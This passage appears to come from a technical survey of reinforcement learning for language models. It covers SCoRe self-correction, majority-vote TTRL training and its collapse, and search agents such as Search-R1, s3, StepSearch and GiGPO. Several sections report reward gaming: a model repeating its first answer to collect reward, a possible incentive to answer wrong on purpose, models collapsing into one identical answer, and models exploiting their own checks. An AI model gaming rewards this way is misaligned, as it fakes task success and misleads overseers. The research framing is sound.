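| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
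| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A dataset of successful corrections contains only wrong first answers, so it has no examples of a right answer that the model should leave alone. After training on it, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged prevented most of these errors, but the model also corrected fewer wrong answers. When the team added these examples to the paired data in the fourth row, the model didn't correct any wrong answers or change any right ones to wrong ones.

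Imitation also had the problem that the wrong answers in the data came from the original model, while the trained model made different mistakes. As training went on, the trained model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own.

With reinforcement learning, the model practises on answers it has just written, not on mistakes from an earlier version of itself. But when the SCoRe team rewarded only a correct second answer, the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which earns as much reward on the training problems as real correction does.

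### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe's first stage makes that shortcut unavailable. Write $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two answers to a problem $x$, and $r(y)$ for a reward of 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Leaving out a weak general drift penalty, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(y_2) - \beta_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

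The second term is a strong penalty, applied only to the first answer, that keeps that answer close to what the original model would have written. Since the model can't increase its reward by writing better first answers, it has to learn to revise them into better ones.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

$$r(y_2) + \alpha\,\big(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\big)$$

A model that repeats its first answer never gets the bonus. With $\alpha$ = 2, for example, the second answer gets a reward of 3 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if both answers are right, 0 if both are wrong and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

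If the first answer's own reward is included, the formula gives a total of 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but only 2 for two right answers. A model could therefore gain by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign of this on MATH, where first answers were right 60.0% of the time with and without the bonus.

Revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised SCoRe's by 4.4, and the headline gain of 15.6 points that Kumar and colleagues report is the difference between these two changes. SCoRe fixed 14.5% of its wrong first answers, against about 10% for the original model, and spoiled about 2% of its right ones, against 30%. It mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8%, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's second answers.

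Revision helped more with code. The team trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, because it fixed 15.2% of the programs and broke only 3.0%. Without this training, the model went from 53.7% to 56.7%, fixing 7.9% and breaking 4.9%.

SCoRe also did well in the comparison that Huang and colleagues had asked for, in which each method generates the same number of solutions. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, a vote among 16 attempts, each revised once, raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 points for a vote among 32 separate attempts.

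### Voting in place of known answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, dropped the known answers from training as well. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions it will be tested on. It samples 64 answers to each question, and the most common one is used as the label. A sample gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the model on 32 of the samples.

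If the correct answer to a problem is 12 and eight samples give 12, 12, 12, 12, 9, 9, 15 and 20, the most common answer is correct. Each sample therefore gets the same reward as it would if the answer were known, and the advantages are +1.00 for each 12 and −1.00 for the rest.

Now suppose the samples are 9, 9, 9, 12, 12, 15, 20 and 31. The label is 9, and the advantages come out like this:

| Answer | Samples | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the known answer |
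|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 12 (right) | 2 | −0.77 | +1.73 |
| 15, 20, 31 | 1 each | −0.77 | −0.58 |

Training makes the popular mistake more likely and the right answer less likely, but the three scattered wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why the method works on hard problems. On AIME 2024, the vote initially gave the right label for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

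The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, got only 12.9% of its answers right before training, so a program that rejected every answer would have been correct about 87% of the time, not far below that 92%. And when a group's label is wrong, the wrong answer gets the positive advantage.

Training still raised the model's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Random rewards can also improve Qwen2.5-Math models but mostly don't improve Llama models, so Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 is better evidence that the votes helped.

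### How a popular mistake spreads, and why training can still work

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what repeated voting does to a single question. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. With a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible response to one round of rewards raises it to

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

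DPO starts from the same exact solution. With $\beta$ = 1, the probability of the popular mistake in the example would rise from 38% to 62%, then 82%, then 92%. A real update achieves only part of that increase, but He and colleagues proved that $p$ still approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its probability.

Taking more samples doesn't help if the model favours a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this kind of error from bad luck in sampling. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote of 15 samples is then right 79% of the time, and a vote of 65 about 95%. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 21% and about 5%. The team's method trains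 more cautiously on questions where the vote is split, which limits the damage from bad luck but can't detect an error when most samples agree on the same wrong answer.

After TTRL training, the model's average accuracy was higher than the original model's majority-vote accuracy. If training on one question had no effect on the others, TTRL could do little more than make the model repeat its most common answers. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) suggest that the gain comes from combining many questions in each update. At practical batch sizes, a question's own samples account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The errors from different wrong labels mostly point in unrelated directions and cancel, while the correct labels push in a shared direction.

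Their measurements support this. In the first batch for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the 256 questions. They calculated that the combined update would still make right answers more likely on 82% of those questions. They also randomly reversed up to 30% of the rewards based on known answers, and the direction of the update stayed the same. Reversing as many rewards by a shared rule that favoured short wrong answers over long right ones ruined the direction. So the method tolerates many unrelated mistakes but not a misconception that affects many questions. The match with known answers also holds only for one update at a time, and a full run with known answers still ended with better results.

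He and colleagues saw the same transfer between questions. They trained a small model on 32 problems where its majority answer was almost always wrong. Its confidence in those wrong answers rose, but so did its scores on two other mathematics tests.

### Collapse into confident error

With longer training, the majority vote stops being a reliable guide to correctness. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems with majority-vote rewards. The model first improved as fast as one trained on known answers. After 400 to 600 updates, its test scores began to fall even as its reward jumped. By the end, it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

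That is an optimal strategy under this reward, because identical answers always agree. For example, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. All its other samples also ended in 0, so it received the full reward. Further training with GRPO can't correct this, because a group of identical answers produces no update.

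He et al., some of whom had worked on TTRL, found the same rise and fall with all five label-free rewards they tested. Some rewarded the model for assigning high probability to its own words. One such reward made answers too short, and two others filled them with repetition. Tuning postponed the collapse to about 1,000 updates at best. The size of the training set mattered more. In runs of 600 updates, training stayed stable with up to 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. TTRL's own AIME and AMC runs used small sets, which may help explain their stability.

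The timing of the collapse was a useful sign of how much a model would gain from training on known answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later under majority voting gained more. Measuring the timing required no labels and less than a fifth of the computation of full training runs.

Several methods make it harder for a model to earn rewards by agreeing on a wrong answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also has the model answer a rephrased version of each question, and its votes stayed accurate where the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

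A model's own verdict can also be a good reward where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A test by He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, already tuned to follow instructions, judged its own solutions and improved from above 60% to above 80%. In similar runs with untuned models, the verdicts became less accurate after about 200 updates, as the models began to exploit their own checks, but their accuracy then recovered.

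### Search agents without answer labels

Documents can provide an outside check on a search agent's answers. In *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) train one model to write questions and another to answer them by searching. Their system, ZEST-Search, fixes the answer before it writes the question, so it doesn't need a vote to choose one.

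In one example, the question writer reads an existing question without its answer and picks a new target answer of a suitable type, the film *Cinderella*. A program then searches for documents that link the film to its director, Kenneth Branagh, then to Belfast and Northern Ireland. The model writes a question that starts from Northern Ireland and has *Cinderella* as its answer. Programs discard questions that give the answer away or lack support in the documents.

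The answering model makes five attempts at each question and is rewarded for matching the target exactly, with a larger reward for correct attempts that use fewer searches. If the share of correct attempts is $q$, the question writer's reward is $4q(1-q)$, which is highest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail. When the reward was instead $1-q$, which always favours harder questions, all five attempts failed on 84% of questions, compared with 44% under $4q(1-q)$. Many of those questions may have been faulty rather than hard.

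ZEST-Search raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model across seven question-answering tests from 21.8% to 38.2%, and reduced its searches from 1.59 to 1.16 per question. It also raised the accuracy of an agent already trained with Search-R1 from 25.2% to 30.3%. Even after training, only 42% of the questions produced were valid, and more than half of the valid ones needed just one search step. Luo and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier version, so their results don't show how close the method comes to training the same model on human-labelled answers.

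## Search-R1, trained to search by rewarding only the answer

R1-Zero could reason only from the knowledge stored in its parameters. Search-R1, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of training but lets the model search for information while it reasons. Jin and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct final answers and gave it no examples of good searches.

### One question, three searches

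The model is prompted to reason each time it gets new information, to write any search query between one pair of markers, and to write its answer between another pair. The prompt contains no recommendation to search or to solve problems in any particular way. When the model finishes a query, a program pauses the model, runs the search, pastes in the three best-matching passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and lets the model continue. A rollout ends when the model answers or reaches a limit, normally four actions. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program adds an instruction to think again.

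One test question asks in which city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model trained on the same questions without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Search-R1 searched for the fragrance and found that the singer was Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace, found that it was McComb, Mississippi, and ran a third search on McComb before answering.

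Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the model checking its own conclusion. That interpretation may be too generous, because the model wrote that it still had to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi was. The extra search did not change the reward.

Other rollouts went worse. When asked which award a book had been a finalist for, the model searched three times in nearly the same words, got the same unhelpful article each time and guessed the wrong award.

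### What the reward counts

The reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues left out R1-Zero's extra reward for correct formatting because their model already followed the format well. The formula in the Search-R1 paper has no term for retrieved evidence, although one passage in the survey by Jiang and colleagues describes the reward as covering both the evidence and the answer. The survey's own worked example gives the reward as exact match.

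In one example, the model was asked for the title of the first album by the rock band Weezer. It found a passage explaining that the album is self-titled and often called "The Blue Album", and answered "Weezer". The answer scored 0 because the reference answer was "The Blue Album". The passage was relevant and the model's answer was arguably right, but Jin and colleagues list this as a failure caused by splitting the question poorly or retrieving irrelevant passages.

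### Leaving the search results out of the update

Search-R1 keeps the pasted-in passages out of the policy gradient by multiplying each token's term by $I_t$, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from a search result. Leaving out PPO's cap on each update, the sum for one rollout becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t} \sum_t I_t \, A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})$$

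This is called *loss masking*. The model still reads the passages, and they influence what it writes next, but training no longer changes how likely the model is to write the passages itself. The penalty for drifting from the reference model also excludes them.

Search results can make up most of a rollout. Each can be up to 500 tokens long, so if the model writes 250 tokens and reads three full results, 86% of the tokens come from Wikipedia. Without the mask, training would mostly teach the model to recite those passages after a correct answer and avoid their wording after a wrong one, neither of which would teach it to search. In Jin and colleagues' tests, masking raised the average score from 34.3% to 43.1% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 26.2% to 30.3% for one with 3 billion.

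### PPO and GRPO

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 with both PPO and GRPO. GRPO gives every token the model wrote in a rollout the same advantage. With the settings used here, and ignoring the drift penalty, PPO gives each token an advantage equal to the final reward minus the reward a second model predicted at that point. Suppose the second model predicts a reward of 0.3 before the search that identifies Britney Spears and 0.8 after it. If the final answer is right and earns a reward of 1, the tokens in that first query get an advantage of about +0.7 and later tokens get about +0.2.

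The scores below are averages over seven test sets, in per cent. Qwen's developers had already tuned the "instruct" models to follow instructions.

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, base | 30.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruct | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 43.1 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 38.5 | 39.6 |

GRPO learned faster because PPO's second model needs time to become useful. But GRPO's reward collapsed in long runs, so the team had to test the last version saved before the collapse. This instability probably explains much of the eight-point gap in the third row. That GRPO run sampled five rollouts per question. When the team sampled only one and used the reward itself as the advantage, training was more stable and the score rose to 41.0%.

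Scores also depended on how many passages each search returned. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 37.5% with one passage, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. Jin and colleagues suspect that one passage often misses the needed fact, while five bring in so much irrelevant text that the model learns to rely less on search results.

### Results on seven sets of questions

The training questions came from Natural Questions, which collects real search queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different articles. Jin and colleagues tested the model on both and on five datasets it had not trained on. Most questions in TriviaQA and PopQA need one fact, while those in 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle need several.

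All the methods that used search searched the same documents with the same retrieval program. The table shows average exact-match scores in per cent, using the better result where the team tried two versions of a method.

| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 13.4 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| One search using the question, then answering | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
| Prompting the model to search as it reasons | 25.5 | 23.9 | 31.0 |
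| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6 | 20.7 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1 | 32.5 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

The paper's headline gains over a single search, 41% for the 7B model and 20% for the 3B model, amount to 12.7 and 5.5 percentage points. The comparison with reinforcement learning without search better shows what the tool adds, because both methods trained on the same questions. In that comparison, search added 9.6, 15.5 and 12.2 points at the three model sizes.

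During the first 100 updates, the 7B base model mainly learned to drop filler words. After that it searched more often, and its reward rose much faster. The smallest base model struggled to learn multi-step searches. It scored 8.8% on Bamboogle, compared with 22.4% for the same model trained without search.

Exact match exaggerates part of the lead over a single search, because an untrained model may give the right answer in a full sentence and score 0. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, graded the answers again with a looser test. It accepted any answer that contained the reference, and asked a model judge about the rest. These are the results for 7B models on six of the seven sets:

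| Questions | One search, no training | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 74.5 | 73.8 |
| PopQA | 54.5 | 50.6 |
| HotpotQA | 46.6 | 54.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 40.1 | 51.6 |
| MuSiQue | 13.0 | 28.5 |

Under looser grading, Search-R1 did slightly worse than a single search on questions that need one fact, and much better on questions that need several. This is a more believable picture of what it learned, because a single search can't use a name, such as Britney Spears, that the agent finds only by reading the first result.

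### R1-Searcher and ReSearch

Two other projects from March 2025 trained models to search without imitating demonstrations. One of them, *R1-Searcher*, split the reinforcement learning into two stages to encourage the model to call the search engine. Jiang and colleagues report that it scored up to 24% above systems that retrieve documents without this training.

*ReSearch* (2025) trained with GRPO and treated searches as part of the chain of reasoning. It trained only on MuSiQue, and what it learned carried over to other question sets. The survey lists ReSearch's reward as exact match, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the method, describes it as partial credit for words that overlap with the correct answer, plus a small reward for wrong answers in the correct format.

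### Partial credit for a wrong answer

The usual measure of word overlap is *token F1*. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. ReSearch's version gives a reward of 0.1 instead of 0 for an answer that is in the right format but shares no words with the reference.

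| Answer | Exact match | F1 | F1 with the 0.1 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| McComb | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Houston | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a group of five rollouts ends in "McComb", "Jackson, Mississippi", "Houston", "Houston" and no answer. Under exact match all five score 0, so GRPO makes no update. Under F1 their advantages are about +1.49 for the first, +0.92 for the second and −0.80 for each of the other three. Training can then favour the rollout that found the right town, but it also favours the one that found the wrong town in the right state. F1 would not have helped with the Weezer album, because "Weezer" and "The Blue Album" share no words.

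Jayadas and colleagues compared these three rewards in a controlled experiment in September 2026. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, on MuSiQue using GRPO with groups of five. Everything except the reward stayed the same, and they ran each version with three random seeds, which set the order of the questions and the sampling. They then tested the models on the same seven question sets as Search-R1. Before training, the model's average exact-match score was 9.2%. These are the best scores within the first 180 updates:

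| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| F1 with the 0.1 minimum | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |

Training with the exact-match reward gave the lowest exact-match score with every seed. If the reward made no difference, there would be a 1 in 27 chance of exact match coming last all three times, and a 1 in 9 chance of the same reward, whichever it was, doing so. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The team also used the test questions to pick the best saved version of each model, which makes small gaps less reliable. With longer training, exact match came last with only two of the three seeds. The third seed ran for about 310 updates, and its exact-match score rose from 24.9% to 31.8%, so models trained on exact match may just improve more slowly.

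The main problem with exact match was that the model often failed to finish. On questions that need several facts, 22.8% of its rollouts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the 0.1 minimum. This makes sense because exact match gives a wrong answer the same reward as no answer, while partial credit gives the model a reason to stop searching and answer. In the longest run, plain F1 reduced searches from 6.6 to 3.4 per question, while exact match ended at 6.2. Among completed rollouts with two searches, the number at which every version did best, the model trained on exact match was the most accurate of the three.

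Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match also left too many groups of five with identical scores, but they did not record how often this happened. Larger groups might have helped as much as partial credit. Results for larger models conflict. R1-Searcher's team found that F1 worked better than exact match at 7 billion parameters. Jayadas and colleagues cite another study, of models with 3 billion parameters or more, in which F1 did worse until the researchers added a penalty. Before that, the model had stopped giving final answers.

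### Paying for more searches

In *LexiHorizon* (October 2026), Nong, Wen and Liu described a direct reward for searching that the agent receives only if its answer earns credit. Their agent works on the live web, where a sensible query can fail because it uses the wrong version of a name. They wanted the agent to keep rewording its queries, but worried that rewarding every search would produce pointless ones.

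A model judge gives the answer a grade $y$ of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With $N$ standing for the number of tool calls, the two main parts of the reward are

$$R_{\text{acc}} = 0.9\,y, \qquad R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005N,\; 0.15) \times R_{\text{acc}}$$

The total also subtracts penalties for bad formatting and repetition, and a program keeps it within fixed limits. Before those adjustments, a fully correct rollout with 20 calls earns 0.9 for the answer. The calls add a bonus of 0.005 × 20 = 10% of that score, or 0.09, for a total of 0.99. A wrong rollout with 20 calls earns 0, because the bonus is a percentage of the answer score.

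The bonus stops growing at 30 calls and is too small to make up for a worse answer. An answer graded 0.75 with the full bonus earns 0.78, less than the 0.90 for a fully correct answer with no calls. But LexiHorizon compares rollouts within a group and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Suppose all 16 rollouts for an easy question are fully correct, and half used 5 calls and half used 20. Their rewards are 0.9225 and 0.99, and their advantages are −1 and +1. The whole training signal then comes from the small bonus, which favours more searching on a question that didn't need it. ZEST-Search's reward favoured fewer searches.

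LexiHorizon improved a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 51.1% to 59.8% on XBench, a test of web research, and by 2 to 4 points on two similar tests. These gains can't be credited to the bonus alone, because Nong and colleagues also lengthened the agent's context and removed all but the five latest tool results from it, while keeping the agent's reasoning and past queries. Doubling the context length to 128,000 tokens raised the share of rollouts with a valid answer from 67% to almost 100%.

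All these rewards still score a rollout as a whole, though other projects also score single searches.

### Is it cheaper to train a separate searcher?

The s3 system trains a model only to find documents, which a second, fixed model reads to answer the question. Jiang and colleagues report that s3 needed 2,400 training examples, compared with about 170,000 for Search-R1, and still found better documents. They also report that training took 114 minutes on five Nvidia A100 chips, compared with 3,780 for Search-R1.

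The searcher begins with the results of searching for the question itself. It then writes further queries, selects useful documents and decides when to stop. Its reward is the improvement over that first plain search:

$$R = \text{Acc}(\text{answer from the searcher's documents}) - \text{Acc}(\text{answer from one plain search})$$

Acc is 1 for an answer that the looser test accepts and 0 otherwise. The team trained only on questions where the plain search had led to a wrong answer, so the second term was always 0. In practice, s3 was therefore rewarded for a correct final answer, much as Search-R1 was, but another model wrote that answer and the looser test graded it.

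For the main comparison, the team had Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, answer from the documents that each system found. No system had trained on medical questions. The scores are percentages:

| Source of documents | Six general sets | Five medical sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 65.3 |
| One plain search, no training | 51.1 | 74.6 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 57.8 | 71.8 |
| s3, 7B | 58.9 | 76.6 |

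Claude wrote the answers behind both medical scores, 76.6% with s3's documents and 71.8% with Search-R1's, so neither score reflects Search-R1's own ability to answer. A plain search with no training scored 74.6%, so s3's training and extra searches added only 2 points, and Search-R1's documents were worse than a plain search's. On general questions, s3 led Search-R1 by about 1 point. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, Search-R1's documents led to better answers with all three answering models the team tried.

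The grading test accounts for some of s3's success. When the team trained s3 with exact match instead, its scores fell to 50.5% on general questions and 70.3% on medical ones, both lower than Search-R1's. The fixed model that writes s3's answers uses full sentences, which rarely match a reference exactly, and it can't learn to be brief because only the searcher is trained. Search-R1 could learn to write short answers, so exact match suited it better.

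The figure of 2,400 also leaves out the work of filtering the questions, as do the 114 minutes. The team started with nearly the same 170,000 questions as Search-R1, had a fixed model try them all, and kept the roughly 70,000 that were suitable and that the model got wrong. The filtering need not take much work, though, because at that rate about 5,800 questions would yield 2,400 usable ones.

Jiang and colleagues, whose survey shares its first author with the s3 paper, caution that this comparison is not a controlled experiment. The two systems differ in what the training changes, which models they combine and how they divide the work, so the gap in data can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The survey also calls s3's searcher lightweight, but the searcher has 7 billion parameters, the same as the Search-R1 model in the comparison. Training s3 took less time overall because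 it stopped after 20 updates, while Search-R1 took the equivalent of 2,100. Each s3 update took about three times as long, because the fixed model had to answer every question during training.

A fairer test would give both systems the same starting model, questions and grading, and compare them after the same number of updates. Until someone runs it, the evidence shows that a searcher can learn something useful from a few thousand hard questions, but it doesn't show that this is because the answering model is kept fixed. The separate searcher has a clearer advantage for developers who use a closed model such as Claude, because they can't change the model's parameters but can still improve the documents it reads.

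## How one final score is shared among the steps of a long task

Search-R1's rollouts normally ended within four actions, so it was tolerable to give each one a single score. A single score becomes cruder as tasks get longer. Take an invented question that asks for the birthplace of the engineer who designed the bridge in a film's last scene. The answer depends on three articles, and one rollout gets there in ten steps:

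| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the film | Finds the name of the bridge |
| 2 | Searches for the film's director | New passages, none relevant |
| 3 | Searches for the bridge | Finds the engineer's name |
| 4 | Repeats the search for the bridge | The same three passages |
| 5 | Searches for the engineer | Finds the birthplace |
| 6–9 | Searches for facts about the town | New passages, none relevant |
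| 10 | Answers | Correct |

Suppose this is one of two correct rollouts in a group of eight. GRPO gives every token the agent wrote an advantage of +1.73, so training encourages the repeated search in step 4 as much as the search in step 5 that found the birthplace. If the agent makes the same good search in another rollout but then misreads the biography and answers wrongly, that search gets an advantage of −0.58.

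These errors shrink over many rollouts, because useful searches appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones. But the more steps share a score, the more rollouts it takes to tell which steps were useful. PPO's second model can help if it learns to judge unfinished rollouts well. Other methods score the steps themselves, as in the PRM800K dataset for mathematics.

### Rewarding new evidence

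Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, gave each search its own reward, made up of a gain for new evidence and a penalty for repetition:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(c_{i,t} - m_i,\, 0) \;-\; \frac{\text{passages already seen}}{k}$$

The question has $n$ reference documents, and search $t$ returns $k$ passages. The score $c_{i,t}$, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the best of those passages matches document $i$, and $m_i$ is the highest such score for that document from any earlier search.

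If the right article in the example counts as a match of 1 and anything else as 0, step 5 earns 1/3 for finding the last of three documents. Step 4 earns −1 because it returns only passages the agent has already seen. The searches in steps 2 and 6–9 earn 0 because their passages are irrelevant but new. The gains in a rollout can't total more than 1, so the penalty for one fully repeated search is as large as the total gain from finding all the evidence.

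StepSearch adds these rewards to a score for the final answer and trains with PPO. It also rewards queries that resemble reference queries. These additional rewards require the supporting documents for each part of the question and reference queries prepared with GPT-4o, neither of which a final judgement contains. The evidence reward is a tool-execution signal, added to an agent-output signal.

On four sets of questions that need several facts to answer, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with StepSearch had an average exact-match score of 36.2%, compared with 32.2% when trained using PPO with answer rewards alone. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 29.4%, compared with 17.9%. Which part of the reward helped is less clear. The smaller model reached 29.8% with the evidence gain alone, but removing the repetition penalty lowered the larger model's score more than removing the evidence gain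 did.

### Rewarding a rise in the answer's probability

IGPO, or information gain-based policy optimisation (2025), needs no reference documents. As Chen, Lu and colleagues describe it in *KnowGPO* (2026), each step's reward is the increase in the model's probability of giving the correct answer:

$$r_t = \pi_\theta(o^* \mid h_t) - \pi_\theta(o^* \mid h_{t-1})$$

Here $o^*$ is the reference answer and $h_t$ is the rollout up to the end of turn $t$, including the search results. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) computes a similar score by appending the reference answer to the unfinished rollout and taking the probability the model gives each of the answer's tokens. The agent doesn't see the reference answer when it chooses its next search.

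Suppose the probability of the right town is 3% after step 2, 10% after steps 3 and 4, and 85% after step 5. Step 4, the repeated search, scores 0, and step 5, the search for the engineer, scores 0.75. Step 3 scores only 0.07, although step 5 would have been impossible without it. Mukherjee and colleagues use logarithms of the probabilities, which narrows the relative gap. For a one-token answer, step 3 would score 1.2 and step 5 would score 2.1.

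The rewards in a rollout add up to the final probability minus the starting one, so an agent can't raise the total by making a mistake and then correcting it. But the signal depends on the model's own probabilities, which Chen and colleagues warn can be unreliable when search results are long and noisy. It also requires a written reference answer, which exact-match training already has but a thumbs-up for a report doesn't provide. *A²TGPO* (2026), a later refinement, compares each gain in probability only with gains at the same turn in other rollouts for the same question.

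### Comparing choices made from the same state

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation) is the only one of the three methods that still relies on the final judgement alone. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, noticed that rollouts of the same task often pass through the same state, such as a particular web page or room. GiGPO groups the actions taken from that state and compares what came of them. If the only reward $r$ arrives at the last step $T$, an action at step $t$ has the return

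$$R_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\, r$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so a longer wait for success lowers the return. The action's advantage is then

$$A_t = A^{E} + \omega\, \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The first term is GRPO's usual advantage for the whole rollout. The second term uses the mean and standard deviation over all actions taken from the same state, and $\omega$ sets the weight of this comparison.

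If the state is the latest search results, steps 4 and 5 share a state, because both start from the same passages about the bridge. With $\gamma$ = 0.95, their returns are $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$ and $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. If the agent reached the same passages in a failed rollout and then searched for the bridge's length, that search would have a return of 0. With $\omega$ = 1, the second term would then be +0.65 for the repeated search (step 4), +0.76 for the good one (step 5) and −1.41 for the search in the failed rollout. GiGPO would discourage the failed rollout's search but barely separate the other two, since their returns differ only in delay. If the failed rollout had never reached those passages, dividing by the standard deviation would have turned the same small gap into −1 and +1.

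Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 90.8% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 72.8% on WebShop. GiGPO's extra calculation took about half a second per update, compared with six minutes for the rest of the update. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the states recurred.

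Web research offers fewer such comparisons, because two agents rarely see exactly the same pages. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each method from the same starting point. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of web research in Chinese, GiGPO scored 37.3%, GRPO 32.9% and IGPO 32.2%. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, IGPO scored 37.9% and the other two 35.0%. Neither step-level method beat GRPO on both tests. Chen and colleagues' own method, KnowGPO, beat GRPO on both, with 38.8% and 40.2%. It treats two rollouts as in the same state if they have found the same facts, but this requires a list of facts for every question and a model to check them.

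When a turn lowers the probability of the reference answer, TreeHCA creates its own comparisons by going back to the point before that turn and sampling other actions. This requires extra tool calls and partial rollouts.

### Where to put the credit for a good search

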